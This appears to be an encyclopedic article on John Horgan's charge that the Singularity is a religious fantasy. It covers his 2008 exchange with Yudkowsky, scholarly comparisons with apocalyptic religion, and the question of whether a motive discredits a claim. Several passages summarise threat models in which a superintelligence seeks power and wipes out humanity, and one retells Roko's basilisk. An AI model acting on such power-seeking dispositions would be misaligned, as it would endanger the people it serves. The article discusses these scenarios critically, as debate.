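# The "rapture of the nerds" objection: John Horgan's charge that the Singularity is a religious fantasy

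## Horgan's charge and the 2008 dialogue with Yudkowsky

The "rapture of the nerds" objection is the charge that belief in a technological Singularity is a religious faith and not a scientific forecast. The Singularity is a predicted point at which machines pass human intelligence and change becomes too fast or strange to foresee. The Rapture, as some evangelical Christians teach it, is the moment in the end times when Jesus takes the faithful to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. The American science journalist John Horgan compared the two in a June 2008 article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He discussed the subject that month in a video dialogue with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who expected machines to overtake people.

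People use the word "Singularity" for several ideas that can be true or false separately, so much of the later argument depends on which idea is in dispute.

### What "Singularity" means

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, started the modern discussion with a 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*. He expected a change as great as the one separating humans from the lower animals, and he defined the Singularity as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". This definition is mainly a claim about the limits of prediction. Vinge traced the idea to remarks that the mathematician John von Neumann made in the 1950s and that his colleague Stanislaw Ulam wrote down.

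The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for the Singularity and a good outcome. He extrapolates from the growth of information technology, above all Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), and expects people to merge with their machines and eventually upload their minds, or copy them into computers. Horgan (2008) quotes Kurzweil's term for the result, "immortal software-based humans", in *The Consciousness Conundrum*. Kurzweil also follows an antiageing regimen in the hope of living long enough to be uploaded.

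In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to improve its own design could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky restated the idea in a 2016 interview, Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In his version, an AI improves itself by an amount δ, which lets it find a further improvement of size *k*δ. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, each improvement is larger than the last and the AI advances towards superintelligence, meaning it is far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. If *k* stays fixed at a value below 1, the improvements shrink and their total can never exceed δ/(1 − *k*), an outcome Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. With *k* at one half, for example, endless rounds of self-improvement would only double the first gain.

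Good's argument does not depend on uploading or immortality, and it does not imply that the result will be pleasant. Even *Waiting for the Rapture*, executive editor Glenn Zorpette's mocking introduction to the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, acknowledged that some versions of the Singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff".

### Where the phrase comes from

Horgan credited the joke to the Scottish science-fiction writer Ken MacLeod. In MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), a character speaks of "the Rapture for nerds". Uploading is possible in the novel, but it hardly leads to heaven. Some people have uploaded themselves, and their machine descendants occupy Jupiter, where the narrator regards them as a threat.

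The wording changed as the joke spread. A November 2007 blog post, *Singularity summit* (2007), used "the Rapture for geeks" and credited it only to "someone". IEEE Spectrum titled its issue "The Rapture of the Geeks", while Horgan kept "the rapture for nerds" in his article for that issue. The version now most familiar, "the rapture of the nerds", is also the title of a 2012 novel by Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross. In *Interview with the Singularity Weblog*, Doctorow (2012) pointed readers to a conversation about the book under the heading "The Singularity Is A Progressive Apocalypse".

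### "The Consciousness Conundrum"

Horgan came to the subject with a settled view of what science can do. He was a former senior writer at Scientific American and, according to Danaylov's *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, director of the Center for Science Writings at the Stevens Institute of Technology. In *The End of Science* (1996), he argued that the age of great discoveries was over and that certain questions, including how matter produces consciousness, would stay unanswered. He also had some sympathy for religion. In an interview with the online publisher Flux (2026), he said that his Catholic upbringing still shapes how he looks at science, and that he likes religion's questions but finds none of its answers any good.

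Horgan, then 54 with a bad knee and a poor memory, opens the 2008 article by admitting that he "would love to believe" that the Singularity is near. He then describes it as a change to human brains, in which chips will enhance them and people will later abandon their bodies and upload their minds. The rest of the article depends on this description, because it makes neuroscience the relevant science.

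Horgan begins with the brain's complexity. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, and one neuron can connect to as many as 100,000 others through junctions that constantly form, strengthen and dissolve. The Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman told Horgan that the same stimulus never produces the same set of signals twice. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory in sea slugs, said "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a conscious mind.

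Horgan next examined an estimate of the brain's computing speed that he attributed to singularitarians, who expect the Singularity and think it should guide what people do now. If the brain has a quadrillion (10¹⁵) junctions, each handling ten electrical pulses, or spikes, per second, and each spike counts as one computer operation, then the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations per second. Horgan granted that supercomputers would pass this figure within a decade if trends held, but he objected to the assumption that spikes account for everything a brain computes. In *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, his 2016 revision of the article for Scientific American, he gave a reason taken from the neurobiologist Steven Rose: brains may also process information through genes and hormones, so the true figure could be many orders of magnitude higher.

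Horgan's case centres on the neural code, the rules that turn spikes into perceptions, memories and intentions. Edgar Adrian found the first candidate in the 1930s, when he showed that sensory neurons fire faster as a stimulus grows stronger. Horgan considered this "rate code" too crude to do the brain's work alone. In a "temporal code", the exact timing of the spikes also matters. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three spikes, so only a temporal code distinguishes them. Other researchers look for the code in large populations of neurons firing together, or in single cells that respond to one particular face. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Horgan that there may be "no universal principle" to find, because brains seem to develop new codes as needed.

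The 2016 text extends this argument with Rose's thought experiment about a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain while he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose argues that the recording still could not reveal what he feels, because his response grows out of his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over. Horgan concludes that nobody could extract a mind from a brain and transfer it to another medium. That conclusion seems hasty, because Rose's past affects his present feelings through the traces it has left in him, and a complete enough copy might carry those traces even if no one could read them. The example shows how hard it would be to decode a mind, which is a different task from copying one, though copying may be no easier.

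The article's other main argument is historical. In the 1950s and 1960s the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon predicted that computers would exceed human intelligence within a generation, but by 2008 Minsky admitted that machines lacked the common sense of a toddler. Horgan gave another example that month on a Scientific American podcast, *One Singular Sensation* (Mirsky, 2008). As a young editor at IEEE Spectrum in 1984, he had worked on an article by the AI researcher Frederick Hayes-Roth, who expected computers to take over from doctors, lawyers, pilots and air traffic controllers. Horgan said none of this had happened, and he gave AI's cycles of hype and collapse as one reason for his scepticism.

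Horgan raised religion only in his closing lines, which The Dish's *The Singularity* reprinted on 7 June. There he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". He found the "yearning for transcendence" behind it understandable in a world of terrorism, poverty, climate change and AIDS, but he thought engineers and scientists should work on those problems instead of indulging in "escapist, pseudoscientific fantasies".

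Horgan diagnoses believers' motives only after concluding that their forecast is wrong, and this order matters for judging the charge. He argues against the forecast on the grounds that nobody has the neural code, that spikes may undercount the brain's computing power and that earlier forecasts failed. Evidence can support or overturn these premises. His diagnosis is that believers yearn for transcendence, and he has little evidence for it beyond Kurzweil's health regimen and the likeness between uploading and heaven. It explains why clever people would hold a belief he already considers unfounded. His complaint about distraction also depends on the forecast being wrong, since work on a real danger would not be a distraction.

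The premises also count more strongly against some versions of the Singularity than others. If no one understands how brains encode thoughts, uploading and brain enhancement look remote, but engineers might still be able to build a superhuman machine that isn't modeled on the brain. Horgan knew the two were distinct, and pointed out on the podcast that Vinge had written about artificial intelligence and that cyborgs and immortality had become part of the vision later. His colleagues doubted the timetable and uploading, but they did not deny that machines could have minds. Zorpette, in IEEE Spectrum, called the re-creation of consciousness in a machine "a matter of time", and reported that three of the issue's contributors, Koch, Giulio Tononi and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were confident it would happen.

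Some of the first readers noticed a gap between Horgan's evidence and his conclusion. Thinking as Hobby's blog post *IEEE on The Singularity* (4 June 2008) praised his account of neural coding but objected that biologists already understand some temporal codes well. A barn owl, for example, locates a sound by the tiny difference in when neurons fire for each ear. The blogger argued that the brain must work by regular principles of some kind, whether or not they are universal, and that it is "just pessimistic" to assume people cannot grasp them. The blogger's answer on the Singularity itself was "Maybe", and the blogger was equally impatient with those who promised superintelligence within 20 years.

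### The dialogue on Bloggingheads.tv

Yudkowsky announced the conversation on his blog on 7 June 2008. It took place on Bloggingheads.tv, a website for video conversations between two people, where Horgan appeared regularly. Yudkowsky, who had never attended college, had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on how to keep a superhuman AI from doing harm.

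The written record of what they said is slight. It consists largely of viewers' comments and Horgan's later recollection, from which the topics are clearer than the arguments. Horgan charged that the Singularity is an apocalyptic religion. He also brought up the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government programme of the 1980s that set out to build intelligent computers and fell well short. By one viewer's later account, Yudkowsky replied that the failures of the 1980s were a poor guide to what would happen over a very long time. If that paraphrase is fair, the reply defends the claim that superhuman AI will arrive eventually, but does much less to show that it will arrive soon.

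Not all of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had done well. One called Horgan a sloppy thinker but judged that he had beaten Yudkowsky, if the contest was over the credibility and status of AI research. The same reader warned that the accusation of religion, however illogical, would return and needed an answer. A commenter in a later LessWrong thread, *bhtv jaron lanier and yudkowsky*, thought that posts already on Yudkowsky's blog had answered almost every claim Horgan made. Both people followed Yudkowsky's work, so the verdict against him probably deserves more weight as evidence of how the exchange looked.

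Introducing the 2016 interview, Horgan wrote that the dialogue "didn't go well" because he had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. He now described Yudkowsky as "no one's follower" and asked him how his vision differed from Kurzweil's.

Yudkowsky made eleven points in his answer. He argued that AI is a software problem, so no one can use Moore's law to predict when it will arrive. He thought humans and machines were unlikely to merge on the way to the first superhuman intelligence. A century after the first cars, he remarked, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He did not expect the first strong AIs to come out of neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with a smoothly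 accelerating curve. The one threshold he cared about was when AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he said no graph could show whether that was near or far. He said good outcomes would take hard work and would not come by default. He had also stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had collected too many incompatible meanings.

Comparing the list with the 2008 article shows that much of Horgan's case did not apply to Yudkowsky. The neural code is an obstacle to uploading, but Yudkowsky's forecast did not depend on uploading. Doubts about counting spikes undermine a timetable based on hardware, which Yudkowsky also rejected. The list dates from eight years after the dialogue, so it is imperfect evidence of his views in 2008. The record of failed AI predictions still applies to him. Although he gave no date, a long run of overconfident experts is some reason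 to distrust the next confident one.

Yudkowsky thought the real question was the value of *k*. He said that chess programs had not met diminishing returns on reaching the human level, and that human ancestors had not needed exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become far more capable. Both observations count against a ceiling at human intelligence. They are weaker evidence for a runaway increase in intelligence, because neither case involved a system redesigning itself. People improved the chess programs, and natural selection improved the brains.

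Horgan also repeated his old charge, asking Yudkowsky directly why it was wrong to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Yudkowsky answered that no one can forecast facts about computers by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them. He conceded in principle that the work could be a distraction. If there is to be no intelligence explosion, he said, then MIRI's work has left the world with fewer mosquito nets. If there is to be one and nobody has learned to control it, the children those nets saved will die anyway. He thought the second case was the probable one.

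### Horgan's later positions

The admission about Yudkowsky did not soften Horgan's view of the Singularity, and his language had grown harsher between the dialogue and the interview. In Scientific American, the science writer Carl Zimmer quotes a 2009 essay in which Horgan called the Singularity "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". A year later, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, Horgan attacked The New York Times for a long, friendly article about Kurzweil. He wrote that smart people's belief in the Singularity proved nothing, since he knew smart Catholics and Buddhists too. He described the 2008 Singularity Summit, where he had debated Kurzweil, as "a revival meeting for the faithful".

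In the 2010 piece, Horgan also disputed Kurzweil's argument that the brain must be far simpler than it looks because its design is in the genome, which compresses to only about 50 million bytes. Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists kept uncovering deeper levels of complexity, and that the decoded genome had so far done little for medicine. The two claims are compatible, because a short set of instructions can produce a very complicated object. In 2008 Horgan had attributed belief in the Singularity to a longing for transcendence, but in 2010 he wondered whether Kurzweil believed any of it or was "just spouting it" to sell books, lectures and health supplements.

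When Horgan revised "The Consciousness Conundrum" in 2016, he added a link to the Yudkowsky interview and kept the closing charge almost word for word. He removed Vinge, leaving Kurzweil as the only singularitarian named in the text. He also cut the passage about Minsky and Simon, the only part of the original argument that would have counted against Yudkowsky as well.

Horgan's most recent statements are more about AI itself than the Singularity. In a May 2026 interview with Flux, he said that he hates AI, thinks it catastrophic for human inquiry and expects it to make people dumber. He conceded that this might be irrational, and that he was badly placed to argue the point because he tries to stay away from the technology. He was more interested in quantum computing than in large language models. He had also become more pessimistic about understanding the brain. Theories of consciousness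 had multiplied over thirty years without converging, and he took this as a sign that the problem has no solution. He had complained in 2008 that the Singularity distracted engineers from war, poverty and disease, and he now called AI an "enormous distraction" from the effort to work out what a human being is.

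## How closely Singularity beliefs resemble religion

Horgan's 2008 article did not compare the Singularity with any religion in detail. Scholars of religion began doing so that year, using popular science books and ancient scriptures, and later fieldwork among believers. Kurzweil's forecast closely matches Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world. Yudkowsky's current belief that superintelligence would kill everyone matches them much less closely, though several recent critics regard the two forecasts as halves of a single story.

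### Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion at Manhattan College in New York, compared two sets of texts. The ancient set included the Book of Revelation, the letters of Paul and Jewish works such as 4 Ezra and 2 Baruch. The modern set consisted mainly of four popular books: *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999) by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) by Kurzweil. Geraci calls the outlook of the modern books "Apocalyptic AI".

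The ancient writers expected God to soon defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer, and then to found a perfect kingdom where the faithful would live forever in glorified bodies. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) draws three elements from this story: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of people into purified bodies. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists four elements, starting with dualism, the division of reality into two opposed parts, one precious and the other a burden.

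Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, argued that these ideas affect people's reasons for funding robotics "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". He does not offer the likeness to religion as proof that the forecasts are false. He also credited the modern authors with candour, since Kurzweil calls his own work a "spiritual quest" and writes of the need for a new religion.

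In a survey that Geraci promoted through the hobbyist site robots.net, 30 per cent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books. This figure doesn't show how many believed what they read, and people who answer such a survey are probably keener than most. When Geraci visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims before. He accepted that practical work on robots does not depend on promises of immortality.

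Geraci's boldest claim is that the hope of uploading arose from the West's long apocalyptic tradition. He uses Japan as a contrast. Followers of Shinto find sacred power in manufactured objects as well as natural ones, and Japanese factories once held Shinto rites to welcome their first industrial robots. Geraci takes this as a sign that religious background shapes what people expect of machines. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci himself asks for more data.

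The sociologist James Hughes writes in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* that people in many cultures have longed to transform their bodies and societies, and that before the Enlightenment they could express this longing only through religion and magic. If he is right, the likeness between Singularity beliefs and religion may owe as much to common human wishes as to borrowing from Christianity.

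### Leaders, timetables and anxiety

In a 2008 paper in the *Journal of Contemporary Religion*, Amarnath Amarasingam classed futurology, by which he meant the forecasting of radical technological change, as a new religious movement. The blogger Jonathan Stray quotes his reasons in *The Singularity is Not Near*: futurology has "charismatic leaders, authoritative texts, mystique, and a fairly complete vision of salvation". Amarasingam assumed that the forecasts would come true and asked whether futurology could then compete with older religions for members, using a theory that treats believers as customers choosing between rival suppliers. He thought it could, provided the science worked. This is a real difference from Christianity, whose promise of heaven does not depend on technology.

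Scholars have also compared Kurzweil with modern evangelical writers. The nearest match is Hal Lindsey, who published *The Late Great Planet Earth* with Carole C. Carlson in 1970. In Matthew's gospel, Jesus says that "this generation" will not pass away before the end comes. Lindsey took this to mean the generation that saw the founding of Israel in 1948, and he counted a generation as about 40 years. He expected the Rapture, seven years of tribulation, the return of Christ, a thousand years of peace and finally a remade cosmos.

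Kurzweil also expects the great change within a generation and describes its stages in advance. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs. The Singularity comes at the end of the fifth, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through all matter. The two men disagree about what causes the change. Kurzweil thinks people will bring it about by building machines, while Lindsey thinks they can do little except accept Jesus.

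Some Singularity believers and some Christians share a confident schedule for what is to come, but many people on both sides reject such schedules. Rick Warren, the evangelical author of *The Purpose Driven Life*, considers it futile to speculate about the date of Christ's return. Vinge's Singularity marks the limit of prediction, so it has no later stages to describe.

The anthropologist Beth Singler attended a two-day conference of transhumanists, who hope to overcome ageing, suffering and death through technology. Speakers there wanted to abolish suffering. She also followed discussions on LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded, where her main case was "Roko's basilisk", a thought experiment from 2010. The New Republic's *Adopt AI or Die?* describes it as a scenario in which a mostly benevolent future AI tortures for all eternity those who failed to help create it. Yudkowsky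 banned the topic and said it had psychologically harmed some readers.

Singler concluded, in Geraci and Robinson's summary, that anxiety underlies both the hope and the fear. Her evidence comes from a gathering of about 60 people and the notorious basilisk episode. The basilisk also has a judge and a hell, which makes it far more like religion than the usual case for worrying about AI.

### Geraci's features in Kurzweil and Yudkowsky

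In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote, "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity." He now believes almost the reverse. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and his colleague Nate Soares argue that a mind's abilities are independent of its values, and that most things a mind could want do not involve living people. They conclude that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity, and they want a worldwide ban on research that could lead to one. Geraci's four features provide a way to measure how far this view is from Kurzweil's.

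Kurzweil is a dualist in Geraci's sense. He thinks a person is a pattern of information that the body holds back, so a copy on better hardware would be as good as the original. Even his dualism doesn't exactly match that of the ancient texts, which oppose good to evil rather than software to flesh. According to Gareth Watkins's 2025 New Statesman essay, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Yudkowsky also thinks that a digital copy of someone's brain would be that person. But Yudkowsky's argument about extinction doesn't depend on this idea or involve an evil power. He expects AI to kill people out of indifference, because it has other uses for their atoms.

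Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both show alienation. Kurzweil complains that humans learn slowly, forget quickly and die. Yudkowsky's brother Yehuda died in 2004, aged 19, and Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that no sentient being deserves death. Watkins concludes that Yudkowsky has been writing "about and against death" all along. This is plausible, but Yudkowsky's forecast offers no relief from what troubles him. He is asking governments to preserve the present order, while the ancient apocalypses consoled people who wanted it to end.

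The transcendent new world is central to Kurzweil, who looks forward to life in virtual worlds and to a universe that wakes up. Yudkowsky also predicts a transformed planet, but one with boiling oceans, land covered in data centres and no humans left alive. He has kept some of his earlier hope. The literary scholar Lee Konstantinou reports in *Move Fast and Kill All Humans*, a review for Arc magazine, that Yudkowsky and Soares think a benevolent superintelligence may be feasible one day if people first re-engineer themselves to be more intelligent. Yudkowsky's thinking therefore still includes a heaven of sorts, but it is not part of the forecast he is known for.

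Kurzweil and Yudkowsky differ most sharply on the promise of purified bodies. Kurzweil promises virtual bodies and endless life, and he expects computers to recreate the dead in enough detail to count as the same people. Yudkowsky forecasts that everyone will die, with no resurrection.

Yudkowsky and Soares's account also lacks two parts of the ancient story that Geraci describes but does not count among the four features. The first is that God has settled the outcome in advance. Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", which says that technological progress must keep speeding up, plays a similar role, but Yudkowsky and Soares make a conditional claim. Their title begins with "If", and they write that their ending follows only if such a story "is allowed to begin". The second is the separation of the saved from the damned, which cannot happen in a disaster that kills everyone.

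Yudkowsky does share the prophets' urgency and near-certainty. Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom at 99.5 per cent. Such confidence needs very strong arguments, and Konstantinou finds a gap in those that Yudkowsky and Soares give. They argue that an AI would seek some power, then conclude that it would seek as much as it could get, but a person who wants to cross the street doesn't need to conquer the city. This objection would be just as strong if Yudkowsky's views didn't resemble a religion.

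### Doom as the other half of the story

The word "rapture" doesn't literally fit Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction, because he expects believers and sceptics to die together. His critics answer that Christian accounts of the end of the world include destruction as well as rescue, so a forecast of destruction alone still resembles part of those accounts.

Millenarianism is the expectation of a sudden, total and usually imminent transformation of the world. Some scholars define it broadly enough to include human extinction. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), the anthropologist Susannah Crockford counts both a golden age and the end of the human race as possible outcomes of one technological version, and says she is using the word in a "looser sense". Extinction qualifies by definition in that sense, so calling people who fear it millenarian doesn't reveal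 anything new about them.

The science writer Adam Becker makes a more political argument. In a passage from The Atlantic that Religion News Service quotes, he writes that those who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who think it will solve every problem. He believes both groups feed enthusiasm for AI by making it sound all-powerful. Konstantinou sums up Becker's view as one faith in which "only the sign is reversed". But that difference matters a good deal in practice, since people who expect paradise want to build superintelligence and Yudkowsky wants to outlaw it. Becker may be right that the warnings help AI companies, but that claim is about publicity and doesn't depend on a comparison with religion. Konstantinou rejects the transhumanist hopes of Yudkowsky and Soares and is unsure whether the two are right, but he thinks dismissing them would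 be a mistake.

Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), an essay for the Social Science Research Council, describes the resemblance in the most detail. Thelot finds six stages in most millenarian stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, a divine rescue and a utopia. In the AI version, people lose their jobs during the trials, a misaligned superintelligence (one that does not share human values) threatens everyone, and researchers who solve the problem take the place of the divine rescuer.

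The sequence works only because Thelot combines the prophecy and utopia of optimists with the threat that pessimists warn of. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect researchers to avert the threat in time, so they want a ban. Thelot also illustrates the stages with an approaching asteroid that scientists deflect at the last second. Asteroids sometimes hit the Earth, so a real danger can follow the same stages. That makes it hard to accept Thelot's inference that policymakers should give the warnings less weight because of the similarities.

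In *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, the historian Nils Gilman (September 2026) describes a conversation with Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired. Kelly, who is religious, said there was "something to 'the rapture of the nerds'". People tell him that AI will either make everyone immortal or kill everyone, and he finds it silly that they allow for nothing in between. His criticism fits much of the talk about AI, but it is less fair to people who give odds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, which leaves a 75 per cent chance of other outcomes.

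Kelly also argued that the Singularity will always seem about to happen. If a quantity doubles every year, a graph of any ten years looks like a graph of any other ten once the scale is adjusted, so every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment before take-off. This is a good reason not to use Kurzweil's curves to predict when the Singularity will happen, but it isn't evidence that machines will stop improving.

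Gilman takes his explanation from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who accused Marxists and fascists of trying to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the final state of history by human effort. Gilman thinks the logic is the same whether the promised end is abundance or extinction, because in both cases a small group of initiates believes it controls a technical process that will deliver the last judgment. This describes the heads of AI companies better than Yudkowsky, who is trying to stop the process.

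Other writers are comfortable describing AI on a religious scale. In *The God Test* (2026), the journalist Robert Wright presents AI as a turning point in the history of life. The New Republic notes that he admires Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Catholic priest and palaeontologist who thought the universe was moving towards a final unity, and that this idea closely resembles the Singularity. Yet Wright's remedy is partly ordinary politics. According to the summary of his conversation on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), he calls for new forms of international governance and a wider moral outlook.

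### The objection that anything can look like a religion

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015), in *Is Everything A Religion?*, looked for religious parallels in the least religious things he could think of. He described investors as trying to please a mysterious power, the market, and following gurus who promise a blissful retirement. He described doctors as priests in white robes who consult thick books and forbid smoking. He found that even not stepping in front of buses has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways and a terrible punishment for sinners. If any well-known figure counts as a guru and any worry about the future counts as an eschatology (a doctrine of how the world ends), every cause will look like a religion.

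Alexander belongs to the community around Yudkowsky, so he has an interest in the result, but his objection is strong against some of the studies. Three of Amarasingam's four marks (the leaders, the texts and the mystique) would fit investing about as well as futurology. Geraci is open to the same objection when he calls transhumanism a religion. He relies on the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as the negotiation of what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman, a definition that might also cover a debate about animal rights.

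Geraci's four features are harder to match. Medicine promises longer life, but not new bodies in a new world or the return of the dead. Kurzweil promises all of these, so loose definitions don't explain why his predictions resemble the ancient texts.

No agreed definition of religion settles the remaining cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Concept of Religion* describes religion as a category that people now organise around standard examples such as Judaism, Islam and Buddhism. Whether a borderline movement belongs then depends on which features of the examples one thinks important. The LessWrong post *Is rationalism a religion* takes this approach to Yudkowsky's followers, who call themselves rationalists. It calls them "religion-ish" because they revere certain texts, dwell on the end of the world and have produced schisms. It also grants that their beliefs are not supernatural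 and that their principles would require them to give up any belief the evidence refuted. One reader replied that these features describe a movement, like veganism or communism. Another asked what anyone would do differently if the label were correct.

In the second half of his essay, Alexander concedes that some causes are more like religions than others, because people build their friendships, their art and their whole view of life around them. In such a community, evidence against a central belief feels like an attack on the members themselves. An observer who notices the likeness can therefore check how leaders treat dissent, whether people lose their friends when they change their minds, and what happens when a predicted date passes. The record for Yudkowsky's circle is mixed. He banned discussion of the basilisk, but he also publicly abandoned the belief on which he had founded his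 institute.

The resemblance to religion doesn't show whether a brain can be copied or a superintelligence controlled. Watkins reads Yudkowsky's work as a long protest against death, but admits that he cannot say whether AI will kill us all. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares the warnings of evangelicals, AI researchers and climate scientists, and raises the concern that religious narratives may lead people to exaggerate the danger from AI. Climate scientists also predict disaster and call on people to change how they live, but anyone who doubts them can check their measurements of the atmosphere and the oceans.

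## Does a religious motive count against the claim?

### Looking in the closet

Yudkowsky told Horgan in 2016 that nobody can forecast facts about computers by psychoanalysing people, and he illustrated the point with goblins. Many people, he said, think it rational to disbelieve in closet goblins because the belief is childish and stupid people hold it. He thought the rational thing was to open the closet. A person who judges the belief by its reputation instead of looking will reach the same conclusion whether or not there are goblins.

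Nobody can yet observe a superintelligence, so Yudkowsky asked what would already look different if an AI's attempts to improve itself were going to stall. Whether they stall depends on *k*, the ratio of each improvement to the one before. If the first gain is δ and *k* is 0.5, the total gain can never exceed 2δ. If *k* is 1.2, the total reaches about 26δ after ten rounds and about 187δ after twenty. The value of *k* depends on how hard it is to find better algorithms, so people's religious hopes don't affect it.

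Besides citing chess programs and hominid skulls, Yudkowsky gave Horgan evidence from physics. Nerve fibres carry signals at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times the physical minimum of heat. He asked why anyone would think the brain's software is closer to the limit than its hardware. This is a good reason to expect that greater-than-human intelligence is possible, though it doesn't show how quickly a machine could reach it.

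Sceptics have also examined the claim itself. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk given in Zagreb that October and published on his website, Idle Words, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski said he can't find the part of his brain that is good at neurosurgery, operate on it and repeat the procedure until he is the best neurosurgeon who ever lived. Brains are too interconnected for that, and AI may be too. He also argued that intelligence belongs to whole civilisations as well as to single minds, and that Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island. Both arguments suggest a low *k* for a machine working alone, although an AI with access to the world's libraries and factories would not be isolated in that way.

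Cegłowski also doubted that a brilliant machine would devote itself to something as simple as making paper clips, because complex minds probably have complex motives. Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, with a parody called *G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* (2017). In it, the dullest man in a country town enjoys a dozen pleasures, and only the genius limits himself to a single mania. A few odd geniuses are weak evidence about machines, but the two men were at least arguing about minds rather than the emotional needs of people who worry about AI.

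### What a motive does to testimony

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where the belief came from instead of by the evidence for it. Yudkowsky objected to something like it six years before he met Horgan. Hughes had described the Singularity as a "techno-Rapture" for alienated and relatively powerless enthusiasts. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, answered that critics must deal with the technical arguments before they can offer religious fervour as the explanation. People who wanted to fly had told stories about winged angels, he wrote, but those stories did not stop the Wright brothers from flying. In a less clear-cut example from Cegłowski's talk, physicists eventually turned base metals into gold, as the alchemists had hoped, but the gold is radioactive.

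The philosopher John Messerly made this point against Horgan in *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?* (2016), writing that he can want things to be true that turn out to be true. He also accused Horgan of discrediting technological immortality by associating it with the religious kind. Nobody hears from the dead, he argued, whereas Horgan himself admits that cracking the neural code might make uploading possible. Messerly concluded that the Singularity is science fiction for now but not pseudoscience. This is a fair answer to the word "pseudoscientific", but something possible in principle might take thirty years or three thousand, so it gives little support to the people Horgan was complaining about, who expected the Singularity soon.

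A motive does matter when the evidence is someone's word. The likelihood ratio measures how strong such evidence is by comparing how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader gives the Singularity a 10 per cent chance and then hears that a well-informed engineer expects it. If such engineers are four times as likely to say so when it is coming as when it is not, the odds rise from 1:9 to 4:9, which is a probability of about 31 per cent.

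If the engineer longs for the Singularity so much that he would have predicted it either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 10 per cent. His prediction is then not evidence for or against the Singularity. The probability would fall below 10 per cent only if engineers were more likely to predict the Singularity when it is false than when it is true, and it is hard to see why wishful thinking would have that effect. In a milder case, where longing reduces the ratio from 4 to 1.5, the reader ends at about 14 per cent.

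Mormon teachers say that a burning sensation in the heart will confirm the Book of Mormon. Yudkowsky told Horgan that people who have learned to expect this feeling may well have it even if the book is false, so the feeling isn't enough to establish a claim that he would initially give odds of a billion to one against. He added that some people will be escapist whatever the facts about computers, so finding escapists among believers in the Singularity isn't strong evidence against it. By the same standard, a critic may discount a singularitarian's heartfelt conviction but may not treat it as evidence against the Singularity.

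The student essay *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* gives 95 per cent confidence that parallels with religion should lower a claim's credibility to some degree, but it leaves open how much. That depends on how far a person was relying on believers' judgment. Someone who accepted the claim because they trusted an engineer who believed it should lower their confidence a lot, while someone who checked the engineer's reasoning should lower it less. The motive still matters a little to the person who checked, because people who want a conclusion tend to collect arguments for it and stop looking for objections, and few readers have time to search for those objections themselves.

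Emotion influences doubters as well as believers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought Kurzweil far too optimistic, conceded in *The Singularity Is Far* that emotion and experience shaped his own view as much as Kurzweil's. His remedy was to give reasons that other people can refute. Horgan made his name by arguing that the age of great discoveries was over, so it would be awkward for him if machines began making them, but that is not evidence that they won't.

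### The record of failed prophecies

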